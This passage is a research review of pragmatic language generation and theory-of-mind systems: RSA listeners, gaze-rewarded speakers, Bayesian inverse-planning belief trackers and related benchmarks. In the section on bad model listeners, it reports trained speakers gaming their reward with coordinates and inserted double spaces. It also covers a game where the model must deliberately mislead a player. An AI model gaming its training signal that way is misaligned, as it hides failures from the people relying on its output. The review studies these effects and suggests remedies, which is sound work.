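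A model listener can also help a speaker who isn't sure what it is looking at. Zarrieß and Schlangen (2019), in *Know What You Don't Know*, gave the listener beliefs about the category $c$ of the object $r$. The listener then scores a word $u$ by how well it would suit each category, weighted by how likely that category is:

$$L(r \mid u) \propto \sum_c P(c \mid r)\,P(u \mid c)$$

In a version of their example, the object may belong to any of three categories. "Left" has a probability of 0.5 for all three, while "bus" has 0.9 for buses and 0.1 for the other two. If the categories are equally likely, "bus" scores 0.37 and "left" scores 0.5, so the speaker should give the position. If the object is 90 per cent likely to be a bus, "bus" scores 0.82 and is the better choice. The two words score the same when the object is 50 per cent likely to be a bus.

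Zarrieß and Schlangen removed six kinds of object from the training pictures, then had the speaker describe objects of those kinds. The speaker used fewer wrong names with the listener's help. For cups, the share of descriptions naming another kind of object fell from 63 to 33 per cent. Whether this helped an automatic listener find the target depended on the alternatives. It found the target more often for three kinds of object and less often for the other three when the alternatives were other objects in the same photograph, but more often for all kinds except buses when they were objects of similar kinds. They set the system to treat every category as equally likely, so they did not test whether it could recognise when it was unsure.

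### Language models as a source of alternatives

The early systems drew their candidates from networks trained for a single game. A general language model can propose alternatives for almost any situation, so researchers would not need to write out the speaker's options by hand.

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) divides the work between a language model and fixed rules. In its reference game, GPT-3.5 (2023) was given a description of a scene containing a coloured shape and had to distinguish that scene from up to eight similar ones. The model proposed several short phrases and was then prompted to judge which scenes each phrase was true of. A rule counted how many of the wrong scenes each phrase excluded. If no phrase excluded them all, the model added a detail to the best phrases and the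 program repeated the check, up to five times. This procedure follows the classic Incremental Algorithm and doesn't use the RSA equations.

When there were four or eight wrong scenes, this method excluded more of them than asking GPT-3.5 directly for a distinguishing phrase. When there was only one, the two methods did not differ significantly. The model was good at proposing phrases but less reliable at judging whether they were true. The program also sometimes kept adding details to a phrase that a person judged already sufficient.

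The fixed rules made a larger difference in a second experiment. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something unusual, because a speaker would normally say "killed". When asked directly, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the ordinary interpretation. Tsvilodub and colleagues then had it propose natural ways to describe each possible event, and a rule excluded any event that had a simpler description than the one the speaker used. The new method chose the unusual interpretation about 80 per cent of the time. On plain sentences with "killed", however, it was right only about 80 per cent of the time, while the direct prompt was almost always right. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so a current model might not need the rules.

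The speaker and the listener may also need different lists of alternatives. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) uses language models to generate one set of alternatives that serve the speaker's goal and another for a listener who doesn't know that goal. RSA models usually give both the same short list.

### Training a speaker on where listeners look

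When developers use a model listener in training, they usually reward the speaker if the listener finds the target. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (September 2026), Wright and Suhr tried a more detailed reward based on where a listener would look after each word.

Wright and Suhr began with Molmo-7B-D, an open VLM from 2024 that can point to things in a picture. They trained a copy of it to predict human gaze, using 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements as they looked at a photograph and heard a description of something in it. They matched each word to the last place the person looked before the next word, allowing 0.2 seconds for the person to process what they heard. The trained copy could predict a path of gaze for a new photograph and description. In a separate set of recordings, its path ended on the target 84.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per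 cent for an earlier gaze model.

Another copy of Molmo was the speaker. It saw a photograph with a red box around the target and wrote a description, and the gaze model then predicted where a listener without the box would look. Wright and Suhr tried four ways of rewarding the speaker's words:

| Reward | Which words earn it |
|---|---|
| Last look | Every word, if the gaze ends on the target |
| Any look | Every word, if the gaze lands on the target at any point |
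| First look | Only the words up to the moment when the gaze first reaches the target |
| Each step | Each word, according to how much closer it brings the gaze |

For the last of these, if $d_t$ is the distance from the gaze to the target after word $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0}$$

Suppose the description is "man in pink shirt with short brown hair" and the gaze starts 200 pixels from the target. "Man" brings the gaze to 120 pixels away and earns 0.4, "pink" brings it onto the target and earns 0.6, and the other words earn nothing. The total can never exceed 1, however long the description is. Under "any look", all eight words earn the full reward, including the three about his hair.

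For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained other speakers with an unmodified Molmo as the listener. It pointed to its best guess, either once at the end or after every word. About 600 people then heard the descriptions and clicked on what they thought each one meant. There were 200 photographs from each of four sets, two of them from RefOI, and a description succeeded if at least two of three people clicked on the target:

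| Speaker | Found the target | Words | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze, any look | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze, last look | 77.7% | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaze, each step | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze, first look | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Pointing, final answer only | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Pointing, any look | 85.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Pointing, each step | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
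| Pointing, first look | 66.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's summary gives the best results as 80.0 per cent success and 4.0 words, but these come from different speakers. The speaker that reached 80.0 per cent used 9.5 words. The four-word speaker did about as well as the untrained model while using roughly a quarter as many words.

Rewarding only the outcome puts no penalty on length, which is like setting the cost term in the RSA speaker equation to zero. One more accurate detail may help the listener and rarely hurts, so this reward does not discourage long descriptions. Which trained speaker is best depends on how much a listener minds extra words. Suppose we subtract a fixed number of percentage points from a speaker's success rate for each word. The speaker rewarded for the final answer is then best if the penalty is below about 0.7 points per word, the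 four-word speaker is best between about 0.8 and 4.3 points, and the two-word speaker is best above that. People largely avoid this trade-off between success and length, since their descriptions were more successful than any model's and only the two-word speaker's were shorter.

It is less clear how much the gaze itself contributed. With the "any look" reward, the gaze model led to 9.5 words and the pointing model to 24.4, so the choice of listener mattered. But the "each step" reward produced descriptions of about four words with either listener. Wright and Suhr ran further comparisons with another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in place of the human listeners:

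| Speaker | Qwen found the target | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing, final answer only | 61.9% | 19.7 |
| The same, with a penalty for each word | 61.1% | 9.5 |
| Gaze, last look | 54.3% | 11.9 |
| Gaze, first look | 54.2% | 5.2 |
| Trained to imitate about 90 human descriptions | 60.3% | 3.3 |

A simple penalty halved the length with almost no loss of success. Imitating a few human descriptions worked better than any of the gaze rewards, but that speaker had an advantage because half the test pictures came from the same collection as those descriptions. Nobody tested either alternative on people. The gaze rewards also didn't transfer well to other speakers. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the "each step" version lowered success from 28.3 to 20.5 per cent, while rewarding the final answer raised it to 53.0. Wright and Suhr attribute this partly to settings chosen for Molmo.

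The four-word speaker became more like people in one respect: it was the only model that relied mostly on position. In a check of 50 descriptions, it averaged 3.3 unnecessary words, down from 13.4 before training, but it was more often ambiguous. On the RefOI photographs with several objects of the same kind, people found the target from 64.3 per cent of its descriptions, compared with 74.7 per cent for the speaker rewarded only for the final answer and 84.8 per cent for descriptions by people.

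### When the model listener is a bad guide

A speaker may learn a code that works on its model listener but not on people. One speaker was trained with Molmo, which can process coordinates because its developers trained it to point. That speaker sometimes gave coordinates instead of a description, though in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Another speaker put double spaces in 53 per cent of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word, which garbled the synthetic speech that people heard. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra spaces gave the model listener more chances to find the target.

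If a speaker has developed a private code, its success in testing keeps rising with the training listener but not with people. Testing on a second model may not be enough. Qwen found the target more often with the "first look" gaze speaker than with the "any look" one (54.2 against 51.8 per cent), but people did better with the "any look" speaker (80.0 against 73.3). Testers should therefore include human listeners and read some of the descriptions. To prevent private codes, Andreas and Klein gave some weight to the speaker's own probabilities, and Wright and Suhr penalised their speakers for moving too far from the original Molmo. Without that penalty, the descriptions in one run shrank to one or two tokens.

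A model listener may also differ from the real audience. If it learned from the same data as the speaker, they may make the same mistakes. For example, if both mistake a brown dog for a cat, "the brown cat" will work for the model listener but not for a person. To avoid this, Zarrieß and Schlangen gave their test listener the true category of each object. The gaze model, by contrast, learned from short human descriptions and was less accurate on Molmo's long ones, though the long ones may also have been harder to follow.

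People may also interpret a machine's messages differently from a person's. *Must AI Spell It Out?* cites a 2024 experiment in which listeners read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT, even though they rated ChatGPT's pragmatic ability highly. A speaker that uses a listener model based on conversations between people could therefore leave too much unsaid. This kind of mismatch appears in testing as a difference in results between audiences, so the test should use people like the intended users and tell them that a machine is speaking.

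The amount of computation is easier to measure. In Andreas and Klein's game, success was 66 per cent with one candidate, 75 with ten, 83 with a hundred and 85 with a thousand, so the last 900 added only 2 points. Monroe and colleagues sampled eight descriptions for each of three colours and repeated this eight times, so interpreting one description required 192 samples. Uncertainty about the listener multiplies the work. If Ruth has eight possible views, checking 100 candidates against all of them takes 800 listener calculations. A tester can plot success and delay against the number of candidates to see when the gain from adding more no longer justifies the delay.

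### Adapting to a particular listener

The speakers trained on gaze learned to address a typical listener who sees the whole photograph, so they would describe a cup to Ruth and to Omar the same way. Re-ranking is easier to adapt, because a developer can change what the model listener sees without retraining the speaker. For Ruth, the system would need data on which cups she can see. It could then remove the tiny cup from the model listener's view, and "the small cup" would score well for the middle-sized one.

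*Must AI Spell It Out?*, a study from November 2026, tested a system that had this kind of information. Its 114 participants each watched 24 changing numbers for four delivery drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Beforehand, the participant received a briefing on either 75 or 30 per cent of the problems to come.

For half the participants, a spoken assistant announced each problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The others had a planner based on RSA, which knew the briefing and predicted how each alert would change the participant's beliefs as the scene went on. If the participant already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the planner could say just "battery low" and use the time saved for another problem. These are the percentages of problems that participants caught:

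| Briefing | Full announcements | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Covered most problems | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Covered few problems | 74.5 | 86.0 |
| Both | 78.5 | 85.8 |

Poorly informed participants gained 11.5 points with the planner, but the difference for well-informed participants was not statistically significant. Simulations had predicted that well-informed listeners would benefit most, since they can fill in the most for themselves. The planner's choice of problems helps to explain the actual result. It announced 94 per cent of the problems missing from the briefing, compared with 38 per cent for the other assistant, and it saved time for late problems, which the other assistant never reached. Contrary to another prediction, participants' beliefs about the scene afterwards were no more accurate overall with the planner.

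Participants understood the shorter alerts. Their first click after a short alert was correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with the 29 per cent expected from the words alone. They could also read the numbers on the screen, but even allowing for this, they were more likely to click first on a problem they had expected. By the end of a scene, they had acted correctly on 95 per cent of the short alerts and 98 per cent of the full ones. The short alerts were judged more leniently, though, because "battery low" might fit two drones and a click on either counted. When two problems fitted an alert, participants caught both 70 per cent of the time.

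The whole planner worked better in the study than announcing everything in order, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to each listener, because the planner also differed in which problems it announced and when. A planner that used the same average briefing for everyone would make a better comparison. The planner also always had correct information about the briefing, whereas a system in ordinary use would have to guess what someone knows. The researchers propose varying the accuracy of the planner's estimate and its confidence in that estimate to find out when short alerts stop being safe.

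Some earlier work looked at learning about a listener during the interaction. The same paper mentions a 2014 dialogue system that chose its referring expressions using a model of the user, which it updated as they talked. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment with instructions given in instalments, guided by where the listener was looking. These were faster than unambiguous instructions, but people preferred the unambiguous ones.

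## Adding a separate belief tracker

Unlike the drone planner, most systems have to estimate a listener's knowledge from her actions and words. A belief tracker is a component that makes these estimates and stores them separately, so the rest of the system can use them when generating language.

### Working backwards from actions

Ruth left her cup in the left-hand cupboard, and Omar has since moved it to the right-hand one. He doesn't know whether she saw him, so he thinks it equally likely that she expects the cup on the left or on the right. She comes into the kitchen and walks to the left. Omar assumes that she would do this with a probability of 0.8 if she expected the cup there and 0.2 if she expected it on the right. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

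$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{walks left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

She then reaches for the left-hand door, and the likelihoods are again 0.8 and 0.2. Omar now starts from 80 per cent instead of 50:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

He can be fairly sure that she is mistaken, and he can say "It's in the other cupboard" before she opens the door.

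This method is called Bayesian inverse planning. Planning starts from what someone believes and wants and works out what she will do. Inverse planning starts from what she does. The full version infers her goal $g$ and her belief $b$ together:

$$P(g, b_t \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\,P(b_0)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi(a_\tau \mid g, b_\tau)\,P(b_\tau \mid b_{\tau-1}, s_\tau)$$

Here $a_\tau$ is her action at step $\tau$, $s_\tau$ is the state of the room, and $\pi$ is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would take that action. The last factor describes how her belief changes with what she sees. If Ruth opens the door and finds an empty shelf, her belief shifts to the right-hand cupboard.

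The likelihoods usually come from an assumption that people are roughly rational, so that an action becomes more probable as its expected usefulness $Q$ rises:

$$\pi(a \mid g, b) \propto \exp\big(Q(a)\big)$$

If someone expects the cup on the left, and walking left is worth 1.39 more to her than walking right, she will walk left four times as often as right, which gives the probability of 0.8.

The result also depends on which hypotheses are included. Suppose Omar adds a third, that Ruth knows where the cup is but wants the sugar from the left-hand cupboard. If all three start out equally likely, and someone who wants the sugar would take each action with a probability of 0.8, he should be only 48.5 per cent sure that she is wrong about the cup. A tracker without the sugar hypothesis would still give 94 per cent.

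### Letting a language model fill in the parts

People used to have to write the hypotheses, actions and likelihoods by hand for every new situation. Now a language model can supply many of them, and a short program can update the probabilities of the hypotheses. The language model can also turn remarks into evidence. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes a system called BToM-EL, in which a language model translates statements about beliefs into logical formulas and inverse planning then relates the formulas to what the person did.

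*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested this division of labour with a method called LAIP. In one scenario, a man walks towards a Japanese restaurant that he can't see yet, finds it closed, turns back and eats at a Chinese one. He probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o (2024) wrote 20 hypotheses about his tastes and estimated how likely each action was under each of them. When a program applied Bayes' rule to these estimates, that ranking got a probability of 48.4 per cent. When GPT-4o had to judge the probabilities directly, it gave the same ranking 1.2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent it would get if all 20 hypotheses were equally likely.

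Gelpí and colleagues then compared having the program apply Bayes' rule with having the language model apply it. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 did much better when the program applied it, but for GPT-4o it made no difference. GPT-4o's judgments also followed the ideal ones when a single prompt told it to go through all the steps, but not when the prompt told it only to think step by step. For a strong model, then, most of the benefit came from considering each hypothesis in turn, which doesn't require a separate component.

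### Scores on videos of people searching

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) applied inverse planning to MMToM-QA, the benchmark with videos of people in their homes. The planner turns the video and text into a list of facts. For each possible answer, a language model estimates how probable the person's actions would be if that answer were right. The planner then picks the answer that makes the actions most probable.

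These estimates need some knowledge of how people behave in the simulated apartments. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on such behaviour and used the change in its probabilities to correct those of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

$$\bar{\pi}(a) \propto \pi_L(a)\,\frac{\pi_E(a)}{\pi_N(a)}$$

$\pi_L$ is the large model's probability for an action, and $\pi_N$ and $\pi_E$ are the small model's probabilities before and after training. Suppose the large model assigns equal probability to the person opening the fridge and walking to the sofa, and training raised the small model's probability for the fridge from 0.25 to 0.5. The ratio $\pi_E/\pi_N$ is 2 for the fridge and 0.67 for the sofa, so the corrected probability for the fridge is 0.75.

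With both video and text, the planner answered 81.3 per cent of the questions correctly. The best earlier inverse-planning system scored 76.7 per cent, GPT-4V (2023) scored 44.0 on its own, and people scored 93.0. These are the results on the questions about what the person is looking for, where guessing would be right half the time:

| System | Input | The person's belief is false | The person has updated her belief | All goal questions |
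|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Text | 42.7% | 2.7% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4 with LAIP | Text | 46.6% | 80.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B in the planner, uncorrected | Text and video | 78.7% | 21.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B in the planner, corrected | Text and video | 80.0% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| People | Text | 76.7% | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| People | Text and video | 91.7% | 83.3% | 88.5% |

GPT-4's score nearly doubled with inverse planning, but it gained only 4 points when the person's belief was false, which is where a belief tracker ought to help most. Both Llama rows use the Bayesian procedure, so comparing them shows only the effect of the correction. The uncorrected model's 21.3 per cent on updated beliefs shows that the procedure can't make up for poor estimates of what people will do.

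### Writing a model of the scene on the spot

The planner also scored about 80 per cent in five settings that were not in its training data, including a medieval castle and outer space. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) instead had a VLM write a new model for each situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash takes instructions and a series of pictures and writes a short program that defines what exists, which actions are possible, and what the character might want or believe. It then reads each picture square by square, and an inverse-planning engine works out the probabilities.

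In one set of tasks, a player collects keys to reach one of several gems behind locked doors. In one maze, he heads for a more distant blue key. If each key opens only one door, this suggests that he wants gem B, because a nearer key would have been enough to reach the others. If keys are reusable, he could equally want gem A, since the same key opens both doors on the way to it. People and the full system changed their judgments when the instructions changed, but the models without the engine still favoured B.

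These are the correlations with people's judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the second column of figures, Gemini had the programs it had written but had to work out the probabilities itself:

| Task | Gemini alone | Gemini with its own programs | Full system | OpenAI's o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
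| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: effort of crossing terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Maze: ordinary keys | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Maze: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Maze: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Maze: keys of another colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Maze: two players | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

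This is the best evidence here that a separate procedure can add something, because the second and third columns of figures use the same model and the same kind of description. The description helped Gemini somewhat in most of the mazes, but the engine helped much more. The last column weakens the case for needing an engine, because o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did about as well without one as the full system did on five of the nine measures.

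The scenes were also easy to convert into a program because they were grids and the instructions listed every possible action. As an alternative, Ying and colleagues had Gemini or GPT-4o describe the pictures in words for a text-only tracker, but the descriptions were too often wrong or incomplete for the tracker to use.

### A robot that guesses its partner's goal

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) describes a tracker that worked with people. A person and a robot arm build a structure from coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how it should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's picture. The robot starts by assigning a 25 per cent probability to each of four pictures the person might have. For each picture, the small model GPT-5.4 nano predicts what the person would do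 and scores how well this matches what the person has done. The tracker uses these scores as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

Five graduate students built structures with the full robot and with a version that lacked only the tracker. They finished every time, in an average of 5.2 steps with the tracker and 6.4 without it. They rated their trust in the robot at 84.9 with the tracker and 81.1 without it. The probability that the tracker assigned to the right picture rose after each update, but there were only two updates per task. With so few people and no significance test, the differences between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

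A third robot had learned the task by reinforcement learning with another program as its partner. The two programs succeeded in all ten simulated trials, taking an average of five steps. When the robot worked with people, four of the five participants gave up in frustration. Like the speakers that learned a private code, this robot had adapted to a partner that didn't behave like a person.

### Turning beliefs into action

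*Belief Without Behavior* introduced MOSAIC in August 2026, a test that requires models to influence another player's beliefs. Marie knows which of two boxes contains a reward. The other player has to work out which one it is from her movements, gaze and facial expressions over ten rounds, and from what she says in three of them. The prompt sets whether she helps him or competes with him, and whether she considers what he will believe. A trial succeeds if it ends as the theory predicts, so when Marie competes and considers his beliefs, she has to mislead him.

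PCM-LLM, the system with an explicit theory-of-mind module, had these success rates:

| | Marie ignores his beliefs | Marie considers his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| She is helping | 90% | 84% |
| She is competing | 92% | 70% |

None of the 11 VLMs, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, did significantly better than 50 per cent in any condition. In one trial with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Marie correctly told the other player which box held the reward. He acknowledged the message, but his recorded preference didn't change and his only step was towards the wrong box.

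Some of these failures have little to do with beliefs. LLaVA-7B scored zero in every condition because the other player never reached either box. The VLMs also had to produce movements and facial expressions in a strict format they had not been trained on. In PCM-LLM, by contrast, a planning program chooses the movements and expressions, and the language model handles only the conversation and the changes in preference that follow from it.

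The same three researchers specified the structure of PCM-LLM by hand and designed the test. They describe PCM-LLM as a "structured feasibility reference", not a like-for-like comparison. They tested no people and no models above 15 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the frontier models of late 2026 would perform.

Every VLM's prompt included a written record of both players' positions and preferences. Marie's record showed which box she preferred, and that box held the reward, but the VLMs still couldn't use this information. PCM-LLM adds a procedure for choosing actions based on the record, so MOSAIC supports building such a procedure more than it supports keeping a record.

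The researchers also trained two InternVL models to imitate PCM-LLM's individual actions. Both got worse at cooperating, although the smaller one became better at misleading the other player. The researchers suggest rewarding the result of the whole trial instead.

### Learning the tracker from data

One way to avoid specifying everything by hand is to train a network that represents beliefs and desires separately. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places and may wrongly think some are closed. From a pedestrian's earlier walks, the network estimates what she likes and which places she thinks are open. The part that predicts her destination receives only these estimates and her current path, so a user can change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes.

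Doering and colleagues found that the network's predictions responded strongly to changes in a pedestrian's desires but very little to changes in her beliefs. When they gave her a wish for a particular kind of place halfway through a walk, such as somewhere to eat, the probability of those places rose by about 34 percentage points. When they told the network that she thought her destination was closed, the probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for pedestrians who were not in the training data. It should have fallen almost to zero, because the simulated pedestrians never choose a place they think is closed. Removing the belief part of the network changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

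The separate parts did not make the predictions worse. For patterns of belief absent from the training data, the network correctly predicted 51.9 per cent of destinations from the complete path, compared with 43.6 per cent for a network trained on the same labels without editable parts. But a component labelled "belief" is not much use as an explicit representation if editing it hardly affects what the system does. Builders can check this in their own trackers by editing the belief component and measuring how much the system's output changes.

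Other proposals give up some of the structure. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) keeps separate beliefs but learns how they combine to make an action more or less likely. *Belief-Aware VLM Model for Human-like Reasoning* (2026) estimates a belief from the most similar situations in its memory instead of using an explicit update rule, so a person has less to inspect. *MindPower* (2025) trains the VLM itself, without a separate tracker, to write out its perceptions, beliefs, desires and intentions before it acts. These include what it thinks the person believes, and training rewards the VLM for keeping them consistent.

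### A record of what people have agreed

Inverse planning estimates what one person believes, but following a conversation also requires a record of what both people have accepted. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* shows how its three lists would work with four abstract figures, A to D. The speaker says "lady facing right diamond head". The system searches the web for matching pictures, finds that they resemble figures A and C, and lists both as under negotiation. The speaker then adds "pointy feet", which fits only A, so the system records A as settled and rules out the others for that phrase.

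The published tests measure how well the system matches a single description to a figure, and they vary only how it searches for and compares pictures, so they do not show whether keeping these lists helps. The scores are also partly inflated, because about 18 per cent of the pictures in a sample were near-copies of the target figure. With a filter against such copies, the system's first guess was right 29.2 per cent of the time, down from 41.7 per cent. The right figure was among its top five guesses 67.8 per cent of the time, down from 83.6 per cent. Picking five of the twelve figures at random would include the right one 41.7 per cent of the time.

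The system also can't remove anything from the settled list. Because so many first guesses are wrong, false agreements could build up, and every later interpretation would have to fit them. A practical record would need a probability for each entry and a way to reopen it when the speaker objects. It should also distinguish possible agreement from actual agreement. In the MapTask, Qwen3-VL-8B tended to treat a landmark that appeared on both maps as already understood, but a record could leave it under negotiation until the conversation confirmed it.

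### When a tracker is worth adding

A tracker makes mistakes easier to find. If Omar's assistant wrongly tells Ruth that the cup is in the other cupboard, a developer can check whether it misread the scene, left out a hypothesis or misjudged a likelihood. With a VLM alone, the developer would need probes and access to the model's weights to check this. Ruth can also correct the tracker's record by saying that she only wants the sugar. Rewording a question doesn't change the record, although the model that reads the record might still misinterpret the request, as some GPT models seemed to do in the Director Task.

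The main difficulties lie in filling in the record. If a system reads each of ten objects correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole scene right only about 60 per cent of the time. Long lists of hypotheses are also slow to check. With 20 hypotheses and a separate model call for each, LAIP needs 100 calls to interpret five actions. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which careful arithmetic could make look more rational than they are. A readable record of what someone believes and wants also raises privacy concerns, because it is useful to anyone who wants to profile her. Doering and colleagues mention the risk that a government could use such inferences to predict dissent.

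Better models also reduce the need for a tracker. In this section, adding a tracker most clearly helped GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and by 2025 o3 could match a full inverse-planning system on several tasks. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve Director Task scenes right without a tracker. Nobody has compared the strongest models of late 2026 with and without a tracker on any of the tasks in this section. A builder should therefore start with the best available model, let it reason before it answers, and put what is known about the listener in the prompt.

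If mistakes remain, the right kind of tracker depends on how the system learns about the listener. When a camera shows what Ruth can see, a yes-or-no entry for each cup is enough. If the system has to infer her beliefs from what she does, as with the cupboards, inverse planning is more useful, especially when there are few plausible explanations and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The tracker should then keep some probability for explanations not on its list, and the system should ask Ruth what she is looking for when no explanation is clearly the most likely.
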